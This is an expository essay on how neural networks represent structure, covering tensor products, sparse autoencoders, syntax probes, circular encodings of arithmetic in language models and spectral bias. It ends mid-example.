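The manifold and symbol views contradict each other only if a network has to use one format for everything. Several researchers think it doesn't have to, but they disagree about how the two descriptions fit together. Some think a network approximates a symbol system everywhere, while others think it uses near-symbols for grammar and something more gradual for meaning. On another view, the symbols describe the task the network learned rather than the network itself.

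### Approaching a symbol system without reaching it

Cognitive scientists have long held two opposed positions on symbols and neural networks. Eliminativists think that symbolic theories are at best rough descriptions, and that theories of the network itself will replace them. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. In 1988, Smolensky proposed a position between the two, called limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, but that an actual network realises one only approximately. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, think their findings fit this position best.

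Their edits to GPT-OSS worked about 90 per cent of the time, so the symbolic structure is real but approximate. The decoder they trained to reconstruct sentences from the vector at the final full stop gives more direct evidence of this. A typical sentence was "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", and an answer counted only if every word was right. The decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of the sentences from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reconstructed 96 per cent when it was instead given the tensor products that DISCOVER had fitted to those vectors, with each word bound to its position in the sentence.

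This is surprising because the researchers had trained the decoder only on GPT-OSS's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that those vectors contain an imperfect tensor product. On their account, the decoder learned to use that structure, and the fitted formula supplies the same structure without the imperfections.

Another possibility is that the formula contains information that GPT-OSS's vector has lost. DISCOVER computes its vector from the sentence itself, with every word and position correctly labelled. If the model's vector leaves it unclear whether "polite" described the runner or the sailor, the formula supplies that information. So the 96 per cent doesn't measure how much of a sentence one could recover from GPT-OSS.

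Removing noise would also improve accuracy whatever the format. Suppose a network places the months on a circle, but context pushes each vector away from its proper place. A decoder trained on those vectors will sometimes confuse June with July. If it receives the average vector for June instead, it will probably be right every time, but that wouldn't show that the network approximates a symbol system. The evidence favours limitivism because the formula that removed the noise was a tensor product, which can't store an average for each sentence and has to build the vector for a new sentence from words and positions. But roles based on grammar did much worse than roles based on word order, so the structure that GPT-OSS approximates at the full stop looks more like a numbered list than a tree.

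What the formula leaves out may carry information that GPT-OSS uses. The decoder only has to repeat the sentence, but GPT-OSS has to predict what comes next, and might use the same vector to encode the topic or tone. McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations from the formula could help networks combine strict rules with loose statistical patterns. When they put tensor products into GPT-OSS, they saw no gain like the decoder's. Even on syllogisms, where the model had the most room for improvement, the idealised vectors barely changed its accuracy, so imprecise encoding doesn't seem to be what limits the model, at least on that task.

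Limitivism is hard to test until someone specifies the limit, because almost any mixture of successes and failures could otherwise count as approximately symbolic. McCoy and colleagues leave the limit open, and their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision and zero noise. If the limit is training or size, tensor products should fit longer-trained or larger models more closely, and the gap between 71 and 96 per cent should shrink. If the fits got worse, that version would be wrong.

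### Switches and dials in one network

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that models move between near-discrete and continuous modes as needed. The functions inside a network allow for both. One example is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Raising the input to a sigmoid unit from −0.5 to 0.5 moves its output from 0.38 to 0.62, but raising it from 6 to 7 only moves the output from 0.998 to 0.999. A unit whose inputs are always large, whether positive or negative, is therefore nearly always close to 0 or 1, while the output of a unit with small inputs varies gradually. Training determines how large each unit's inputs are.

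Boleda expects language models to use both modes because language is mixed. "A student" takes "is" and never "are", but "a group of students" can take either because the plural meaning of "group" interferes with the grammar. The choice between "fast" and "swift" follows no firm rule.

Most of her evidence concerns grammar. In an older translation model, changing the activation of one neuron at the word "supported" turned the French translation from the past tense to the present. Another neuron controlled gender in Spanish and changed the translation of "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*, which is also grammatical but can only refer to political parties. In BERT, an early language model from Google, one attention head links possessives such as "its" to their nouns, even when five tokens separate them, while another spreads its attention broadly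 with no clear pattern. GPT-2 small uses a short procedure to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress it, and a third group copies the remaining name. A larger version of GPT-2 reuses parts of this procedure in a task about the colours of objects.

Boleda calls behaviour near-discrete if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. This definition measures how localised the handling is, not how discrete. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku would nearly qualify because it occupies six dimensions, affects the output and has a clear interpretation, yet it is one of the best examples of a continuous representation. A better test would be to change an activation gradually and see whether behaviour jumps, as Gupta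 and colleagues did with weekdays. This test could show that Boleda's view is wrong, because on that view tense and number should produce jumps, and shades of word meaning should produce gradual changes.

Mallory divides a network by operation instead of by subject matter. The number that identifies a token is an arbitrary label, since token 500 needn't have more in common with token 501 than with token 9,000. Directions in activation space do carry content, and attention heads make the distances between vectors usable too, by computing dot products. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress everything into one vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. So there are two separate questions, which dimensions the vectors vary along and which of those dimensions later operations are sensitive to. In the small network that reported the largest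 number so far, for example, one operation used only the direction for size and another used the rest of the curve.

This implies that a network with no built-in way to compare vectors should have trouble using the relations between them. The multi-layer perceptrons that Li and Webb trained seem to be a counterexample, since they appear to match names to attributes without attention heads. Their layers may have learned something equivalent to a dot product. If ordinary layers can easily learn such comparisons, we can infer less about a network's formats from its architecture than Mallory suggests.

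### Symbols in the task, vectors in the network

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the computational level, the problem a system solves, from the algorithmic level, the representations and steps it uses to solve it. For example, two calculators can both add, one using decimal digits and the other binary digits. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) puts symbols at the computational level and vectors at the algorithmic level. In their view, logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, and neural networks increasingly explain how minds approximate the solutions.

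Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now pass many of the tests that used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks can also match people's departures from the rules. In experiments on learning and combining new rules, people used heuristics that a purely symbolic model lacks, and networks trained across many small tasks best captured the variety of their answers. But these networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, such as human language and computer code, so Griffiths and colleagues still want to include symbols in the description of the problem.

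But if symbols described only the problem, we would have no particular reason to expect them inside the network. The edits that McCoy (an author of both papers) and his colleagues made to GPT-OSS suggest that at least some symbols are part of the algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, since they expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that simply implement symbol systems and networks that make symbols unnecessary. Because that position covers many possibilities, it is less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

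Their claim about minds is easier to test. They call for tasks that differ from a model's training data and are fair to both people and machines, scored on error patterns and response times as well as accuracy. Two systems can solve the same problem by different methods, and the difference often shows in their mistakes. If networks and people made unrelated mistakes, networks would be a poor account of how people think, even if both solved the same symbolic problem.

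### One vector with both properties

Steven Piantadosi and colleagues argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024) that there is no need to choose, because vectors can have similarity and symbolic structure at once. Distances between vectors account for how alike two concepts are, and binding operations account for definitions and relations. A property of tensor products makes this concrete. The dot product of two filler-role pairs is the product of the separate dot products:

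(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ s) = (f · g) × (r · s)

Suppose the fillers are months, placed 30° apart on a circle of radius 1, and the roles are "departure" and "return", with perpendicular role vectors of length 1. A trip is the sum of two filler-role pairs. Compare a trip that leaves in June and returns in September with two others:

- leave in July, return in October: cos 30° + cos 30° = 1.73, out of a maximum of 2
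- leave in September, return in June: cos 90° + cos 90° = 0

The encoding gives the trip a month later a similar vector and the reversed trip a quite different one. A plain sum of the two months would give the reversed trip the same vector as the original. If dates vary continuously, the vectors for all possible trips form a smooth, doughnut-shaped surface, so the encoding is manifold-like as well as syntactic.

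This shows only that both descriptions could be true. McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products allow continuous fillers, and even blends such as a departure that is 0.7 June and 0.3 July, but they tested only discrete fillers. The claim that concepts are vectors is compatible with almost anything one might find in a network. The narrower claim that the same circle of months appears in every role could be false. If the network arranged departure months and return months in unrelated ways, it would have curves and positions but no reusable fillers.

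### How a sparse autoencoder divides a circle

Anyone who expects to find both formats needs a way to tell them apart, and the usual tools are not neutral. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where each d is a learned direction of length 1 and no amount z is negative. If negative amounts were allowed, two perpendicular directions could describe every point on a circle. Without them, it takes at least three directions to reach all the way round.

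Suppose a network encodes the time of year as a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder has learned six directions, A to F, spaced 60° apart. The autoencoder represents a point at angle θ between A (at 0°) and B (at 60°) as sin(60° − θ)/sin 60° times A plus sin θ/sin 60° times B.

| Position on the circle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
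| 45° | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 60° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75° | 0 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The reconstruction is exact, but the output is a list of six features, each active over a third of the circle and strongest at the middle of that arc. An analyst might reasonably label them "midwinter", "early spring" and so on. Nothing in the circle corresponds to these divisions, and turning all six directions by 10° would give an equally good reconstruction. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, this kind of freedom may explain why sparse autoencoders often learn different features each time researchers train them.

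Sparsity also favours finer divisions. Some autoencoders limit how many features can be active, and others penalise the sum of their activations. With n evenly spaced directions, the worst case is a point halfway between two neighbours. If only one feature can be active, the error there is sin(180°/n). If two can be active, the reconstruction is exact and the activations add up to 1/cos(180°/n). Both values fall as n increases.

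| Directions | Error with one active feature | Sum of amounts with two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 36 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Both numbers fall as n grows, so an autoencoder with spare features will tend to split a circle into more pieces than its shape requires, much as ten features covered the character-count curve.

Real autoencoders have to share their features among many concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports an experiment on this sharing, with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, mixed together in 128 dimensions. It distinguishes three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape and acts as a coordinate system for it. In *shattering*, different features cover different parts of the shape. In *dilution*, many partly redundant features overlap without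 forming a compact group. Capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer could be active and were diluted when more could. So the same shapes could look like coordinate systems or collections of fragments, depending on how many active features the researchers allowed.

Five types of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution, using many more features to reconstruct a curve than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others for the final digit, each active for years that end in the same digit. The final-digit features are hard to dismiss as a product of the autoencoders, because on a simple smooth curve 1957 and 1967 would have little in common that 1962 lacked. The model probably encodes years partly by their digits, as well as by their order.

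The researchers could often reassemble the fragments by looking at which features are active together. They write sᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and fit a model borrowed from physics, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ captures how often a feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ the direct link between two features. In the circle example, A and D are on opposite sides and never active together, so their link is strongly negative. That marks them as parts of one shape, although they point in opposite directions. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, seven unrelated symbols for the weekdays would also never be active together, so a group found this way could be either a curve or a set of alternatives.

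### Fitting the curve directly

Another option is to look for a curve from the start. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a method for this, the Manifold Probe. The researcher supplies a value z for each input, such as the year a song came out. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict z itself from the activations x. The Manifold Probe also learns which function of z to predict, by choosing f, w and b to minimise the average of

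(f(z) − w · x − b)²

with f scaled so that it can't shrink to zero. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A further regression finds the direction uₖ in activation space that goes with each function fₖ, and the estimated curve is u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + ….

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and found a curve for release dates. Adding a point on the curve to the activations at the end of a title made the model more likely to give the corresponding year. The effect depended heavily on the layer and the target year, and it disappeared by layer 20 of 32.

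He then rotated the first five functions so that each was close to zero over most of its range, which turned them into features that separate the decades. When he did the same for 17,381 places in the United States, he got many features that each pick out a single state. A rotation changes the axes but not the points, so the smooth timeline and the list of decades describe the same object.

The probe is biased in the opposite direction from a sparse autoencoder. It adds a multiple of ∫ f″(z)² dz to the error, which penalises functions that bend sharply, so it tends to smooth separate states into a curve. The data determine the size of the penalty, and Modell's functions were flexible enough to change direction several times a year, so a large jump at the start of each decade would probably have shown up. But a good smooth fit doesn't establish that the model uses the values in between, and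 showing that still takes an experiment like the one with weekdays.

### Structure that is not in any feature

Researchers could also be wrong to assume that everything a network has learned has a representation they can find. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised this assumption in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The hypothesis is that a network's mechanisms break down into atomic features, each a direction in activation space with its own function and, in most versions, its own meaning. Smith argued that finding many such directions is not strong evidence that all of a network's mechanisms break down into them.

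One of Smith's objections is that features don't explain understanding. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept. The only good answer is to describe what the rest of the network does with the feature, so he recommends starting from function and using it to interpret representations. He also draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. Dennett's example was a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early because of how it searches for moves, although no part of the program contains a rule to do so.

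In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He also thought the field had largely moved away from it. He thought sparse autoencoders were still useful for exploration, but not for finding a network's true variables.

The same argument applies to roles and curves. A network might treat subjects consistently without having any vector for "subject", in which case neither description would fit its internals. Editing can also test this possibility, since the network would follow the rule but editing any proposed representation of the rule would fail to change its behaviour in the predicted way. The edits to GPT-OSS mostly succeeded, so much of the structure it uses on those tasks seems to be explicit. The one edit in ten that failed could reflect tacit structure, but could equally reflect noise or a poor choice of roles.

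## Whether trees and arithmetic held in geometry count as syntax

Supporters of the manifold view and supporters of the symbol view both claim two of the best-known findings about networks as evidence. In language models, distances between word vectors approximate distances in the sentence's syntax tree, and networks can add numbers by combining angles on circles. Goodfire lists family trees, alongside the colour wheel and the months, as geometric relationships in the world whose structure networks reflect. McCoy and colleagues cite the tree finding as evidence that language models encode a lot of syntax, and supporters of the program-synthesis view treat the addition procedure as a learned program.

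A network could hold a tree in its geometry without using that geometry as syntax. To tell the two apart, we can ask:

- whether a later layer can recover the constituents, such as the subject of a sentence or one of the numbers in a sum
- whether the encoding reuses its parts, so that a word keeps its vector when it changes role, and a role keeps its vector whatever fills it and whichever clause it belongs to
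- whether a whole structure can fill a role in a larger one
- whether the network's behaviour depends on the encoding

An encoding can be syntactic without nesting, but it needs the other three properties.

### A tree as a set of distances

Linguists often describe a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on and has no separate nodes for phrases. In "cats chase small dogs", "cats" and "dogs" depend on the verb, and "small" depends on "dogs". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "cats" and "small" are three links apart.

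In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for these distances in language models with a tool they called a structural probe. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, describe it as a single matrix B, trained so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words at some layer and d(i, j) is the number of steps between them. Training adjusts B on sentences that people have parsed by hand, and the test is whether the same B works on new sentences.

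It may seem odd that a squared distance could count steps, but there is a simple way to make the match exact. Put the verb at the origin, give every link its own direction at right angles to all the others, and move one unit along that direction for each link:

```
            chase (0, 0, 0)
            /             \
   cats (1, 0, 0)     dogs (0, 1, 0)
                           |
                     small (0, 1, 1)
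```

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Steps in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats, chase | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chase, dogs | (0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, small | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| cats, dogs | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| chase, small | (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| cats, small | (1, −1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

By Pythagoras's theorem, each link on the path adds exactly 1 to the squared distance. Unsquared distances couldn't match the path lengths if a verb had three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 unit from the verb and 2 units from every other dependent. Any two dependents would then have to lie on directly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

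The same construction can represent any tree as vectors. Hewitt and Manning's contribution was finding that trained models come close to it, and that one B works across sentences. The distances also determine the whole undirected tree, because, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves, each set of tree distances belongs to exactly one. In practice the distances are approximate, and researchers rebuild the tree with a standard method such as Prim's algorithm, which keeps adding the shortest link that connects a new word (*Derivational Probing*, 2025).

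But these distances don't solve the binding problem. In both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", each noun is one step from the verb and two steps from the other noun, so the structural probe can't distinguish the sentences. The exact construction also has no reusable roles, because each link has its own direction and the link to one subject has nothing in common with the link to another.

### A direction for each grammatical relation

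Diego-Simón and colleagues suspected that the missing information lay in the links' directions. They trained a polar probe, in which distance still shows whether two words are linked. Links of the same type, such as verb to subject, point the same way, and links of different types are at right angles. If "cats" lies in the subject direction from "chase" and "dogs" in the object direction, swapping the two nouns swaps their positions.

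They tested the probe on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large. On average, its directions distinguished types of relation with an AUC of 95 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the structural probe and 80 per cent for the raw activations. The raw score is probably so high because nouns, verbs and other word classes already cluster together. When the researchers trained the same probe on a language model with random weights, it did no better than chance, so the probe can't have created the pattern by itself.

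Recovering whole trees is harder. At the best layer, the probe correctly identified 70 per cent of links, including their type and direction, from BERT-large, 63 per cent from Llama 2 and 61 per cent from Mistral. It did best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than Llama 2's 4,096.

There is also some evidence that models reuse these directions at different levels of a sentence. The researchers compared sentences like "The book fascinates my teacher" with sentences like "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". After the probe's transformation, the words of the main clause had almost the same positions in both, and links inside the added clause pointed in much the same directions as links of the same type outside it.

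#### Why the two aims conflict

This code cannot be exact for many ordinary sentences. If every link of a given type were the same vector of length 1, both adjectives in "small grey dogs" would lie at the same point, one adjective vector from "dogs", although they are two links apart in the tree.

Longer sentences have a related problem. Take "Cats that chase mice fear dogs that children love", and write s for the subject direction, o for the object direction and r for the link from a noun to its relative clause. With "fear" at the origin, the positions are

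mice = s + r + o

children = o + r + s

Addition loses the order of the steps, so "object inside the clause about the subject" and "subject inside the clause about the object" are the same point, although the words are six steps apart in the tree. The toy tree scheme with two interchangeable matrices failed for the same reason.

Sharing directions between links makes roles reusable but puts some different tree positions at the same point. Giving every link its own direction would keep the distances exact, but the roles would no longer be reusable. A trained probe can only balance the two, so the polar code is at best a partial record of a nested tree. The model may well still separate words like "mice" and "children" in dimensions the probe doesn't use.

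### What misleads the probes

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested both probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 constructed sentences. The probes were less accurate when linked words were further apart or deeper in the tree. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

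When just one prepositional phrase separated a subject from its verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The distance between a subject and its verb mattered more than how deeply they were nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost pair, "fox" and "protects", is the deepest but also the closest together, and the probe found such pairs more reliably than the outer ones.

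These errors suggest that much of what the probes detect is how close words are to each other in the sentence. But the probes did far better than a baseline that used only word distance. The predictability of the words also made little difference, so the probes don't seem to depend on which words usually go together.

The errors may come from the probe rather than the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases the probe. They add that a linear probe would distort syntax encoded on a curved surface, and that the models might represent some structures badly. To narrow down the cause, one could check whether a model produces the right verb form in the sentences that the probe parses wrongly. If it does, it must represent the subject in a way that the probe doesn't capture.

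Both studies only read activations, so neither tests whether the models use the structure.

### Editing the sentence inside the model

In the experiments by McCoy and colleagues, the answer depends on the token. At the final full stop, word-order roles beat syntactic ones, possibly only because the researchers had trained the decoder to write the sentence out in order. They therefore trained new decoders to write out either a bracketed phrase tree or a dependency tree. Word-order roles still did best, so these decoders were probably computing the tree themselves from the order of the words.

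This doesn't contradict the probes, which compare the vectors of the words themselves. A model could spread the tree across those vectors and keep only a list at the end. The edits to GPT-OSS in the passive and tense tasks support this. Edits that respected sentence structure worked, while mismatched edits, which made the right change only in word order, mostly failed. The successful edits can't have worked by changing a built-in position signal, because GPT-OSS doesn't add one to its vectors and uses position only when attention heads compare tokens.

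Mismatched edits sometimes worked with relative clauses, and the direction of the move mattered. The researchers tried four mismatched edits that moved an adjective to a later position. Three worked at most 4 per cent of the time, and the other worked 38 per cent. Of the four that moved an adjective to an earlier position, three worked between 39 and 61 per cent of the time.

The sentence encodings have most of what a syntactic representation needs. One can recover the words, move them between roles and predict what the model will do. The evidence that a role is represented the same way in different clauses is weaker, since it comes mainly from the polar probe, which doesn't test whether the model uses the structure it finds. One could test this by swapping the subject and object directions inside an embedded clause and checking whether the model's passive sentence changes to match.

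Nesting is less certain. To move a relative clause from the object to the subject, McCoy and colleagues had to edit many filler-role pairs. This shows that the model represents where the clause belongs, but not that it represents the clause as a single filler. The full-stop experiment had no sentences with one relative clause inside another, so it doesn't test deeper nesting.

### Adding by turning a dial

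In arithmetic, a geometric code can be exact. Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to do it. The network places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number, and uses several circles with different values of k. It then adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

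cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is a point at the angle of the sum. If the sum passes p, the point wraps around the circle.

To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 on the circle with k = 1, start from their coordinates:

5 = (−0.223, −0.975)

4 = (−0.901, −0.434)

The coordinates of the sum are

cosine: 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine: 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

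This is the position of 2, which is right because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The network scores each possible answer by the dot product of its position with this point, and adds up the scores from all its circles:

| Possible answer | One circle (k = 1) | Two circles (k = 1, 2) | Three circles (k = 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
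| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The right answer is only 0.38 ahead of its neighbours with one circle, but 3.5 ahead with three. Extra circles matter more when p is larger, because each circle then holds more numbers.

The procedure, known as the "Clock", gives the right answer for every pair of whole numbers. But finding circles in a network isn't enough to tell which rule it follows. A rival procedure, the "Pizza", better describes some transformers trained on the same task (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*).

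### Numbers in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, encode the numbers from 0 to 99 on a similar shape, which they call a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads copy both numbers' helices to the last token, the middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer.

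To test this, they gave the model a sum and replaced the activations for its first number with the fitted helix for another number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's full activations and 6.1 for a generic summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. But the generic summary did better than the helix on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the model probably uses something else as well for those tasks.

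Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around a circle of 12 months. It does the addition at layer 18, but the circle for the resulting month doesn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

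Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a short account of the same work, explains how the model does this sum. It works out the remainders separately:

- modulo 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- modulo 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- modulo 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all have these same three remainders, so distinguishing them also requires larger circles. Feucht and colleagues found circles of 20, 50 and 100.

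Zeroing a group of 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 deal with odd and even numbers. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer, much as the scores in the modulo 7 example are closer together with fewer circles.

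The researchers also copied activations between tasks. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". In the other direction, from a question about months into an addition problem, the model never answered with a month. More than 60 per cent of the time, it gave the expected number or that number plus 100, such as 14 or 114. All the circle sizes they found divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

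#### How much the circles explain

Goodfire concludes that the circles are "real computational objects used by the network", because moving the activations around them changes the answer. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size to get clear results. Feucht and colleagues say this may mean the circles can't override later computation by themselves. The exchanges between tasks are better evidence, because they used activations the model itself had produced.

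Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the circles. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3 per cent of their questions about months, in which the sum could be as high as 96. They then trained it to move its encodings of the two inputs towards perfect circles, without any feedback on its answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, slightly more than the 71.9 per cent from training on the answers. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to only 37.3 per cent, and copying a random set of directions made as little difference. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain.

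So training on the circles must also have changed something else that matters. The model may still use the circles, though. Feucht and colleagues found that when the original model got a month wrong, it had often added correctly. The right sum was present in 63 per cent of their tests on such questions. For "twenty months after October", it might reach 30 and then fail to turn 30 into June. If the usual problem is converting the sum into a month, more accurate inputs to the addition wouldn't help much.

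### Whether a sum has parts

Just before the addition at layer 18, the starting month and the number of months to add are separate constituents. Feucht and colleagues could replace either one without disturbing the other, and the model gave the answer for the new combination more than 95 per cent of the time. About 17 of the 28 neurons also take the two as separate inputs. One responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. This encoding records which quantity has which role, unlike a plain sum of word vectors.

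After the addition, the parts are no longer separately available. Success at replacing the starting month fell by about 80 points. This is expected, because the value 14, unlike the expression "6 + 8", has no constituents and could also have come from 5 + 9.

The point for a sum on the modulo 7 circle can't be a tensor product of the two numbers, because then changing the first number from 5 to 6 would always move the point by the same vector. Instead, the change moves it by (0.85, 0.19) if the second number is 0 and by (−0.68, −0.54) if it is 4. If some of GPT-OSS's vectors already contained partial results, this might partly explain why arithmetic was the only task on which it failed the hidden-combination test.

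With one exception, the neurons that matter for adding months, weekdays and hours are among the 28 that matter for adding ordinary numbers. "August" and "8" can therefore fill the same slot, much as a function in a program accepts any suitable value. This is good evidence for a reusable addition operation with separate inputs, but it isn't evidence of a tree.

In principle, the procedure could also nest, because the sum has the same circular form as its inputs and so could be an input to another addition. But information only moves forward through the layers, so within a single token's pass, the output of layer 18 can't return to layer 18. To compute (6 + 8) + 3, the model would need another adder in a later layer or have to continue at a later token. Feucht and colleagues tested only single additions. GPT-OSS can work out expressions with two operations, but McCoy and colleagues didn't trace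 how it combines them.

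## Which functions gradient descent learns first

Finding circles or filler-role pairs in a trained network doesn't explain why training produced them. A separate body of theory studies which functions gradient descent learns quickly, slowly or hardly at all. Here, a function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of which vectors the network uses in between. Most of this work uses small networks and artificial data, for which one can calculate how training proceeds.

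### Slow waves before ripples

Suppose a network has to learn a curve made of a slow wave plus a ripple with ten times as many cycles. Changing the weights to correct the output at one input also shifts the outputs at others. Let K be the table of these side effects, so that Kᵢⱼ measures how much a correction at input j moves the output at input i. While the weights are still close to their starting values, K hardly changes, and one step of gradient descent turns the list of errors r into

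r − ηKr.

Each eigenvector of K is then a pattern of errors that shrinks independently of the others. A fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of it remains after t steps, where λ is its eigenvalue. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits up this way in networks with far more weights than they need.

A correction at one input mostly moves nearby outputs in the same direction. In a slow wave, neighbouring errors have the same sign, so the corrections reinforce each other. In a ripple, they largely cancel. Slow waves therefore have the larger eigenvalues, for much the same reason that they dominate the word counts that put the months on a circle. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency.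 If each step removes 10 per cent of the error in the slow wave, it removes only 0.1 per cent of the error in the ripple:

| Steps | Slow-wave error remaining | Ripple error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 500 | 0% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 0.7% |

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) named this tendency spectral bias. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured it in image classifiers. Changes to training that improved accuracy on one standard image set tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class. The strength of the bias depends on the network's nonlinear function. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), functions with a kink, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, weaken it.

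Spectral bias supports the manifold view only indirectly, for two reasons. First, a function is smooth only relative to how its inputs are encoded, and token numbers have no useful notion of closeness until the network has learned one. Second, the calculation assumes that K stays nearly fixed, which means that the network's internal features hardly change, so we can infer little from it about the representations that training builds.

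### A family tree learned from the top

Features do change in a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, with no nonlinear step. It can represent nothing that a single matrix couldn't, but it learns differently because each matrix's gradient depends on the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved its learning equations exactly for small initial weights. This is a slightly enlarged version of one of their examples, in which the network receives an item and has to produce its properties:

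| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
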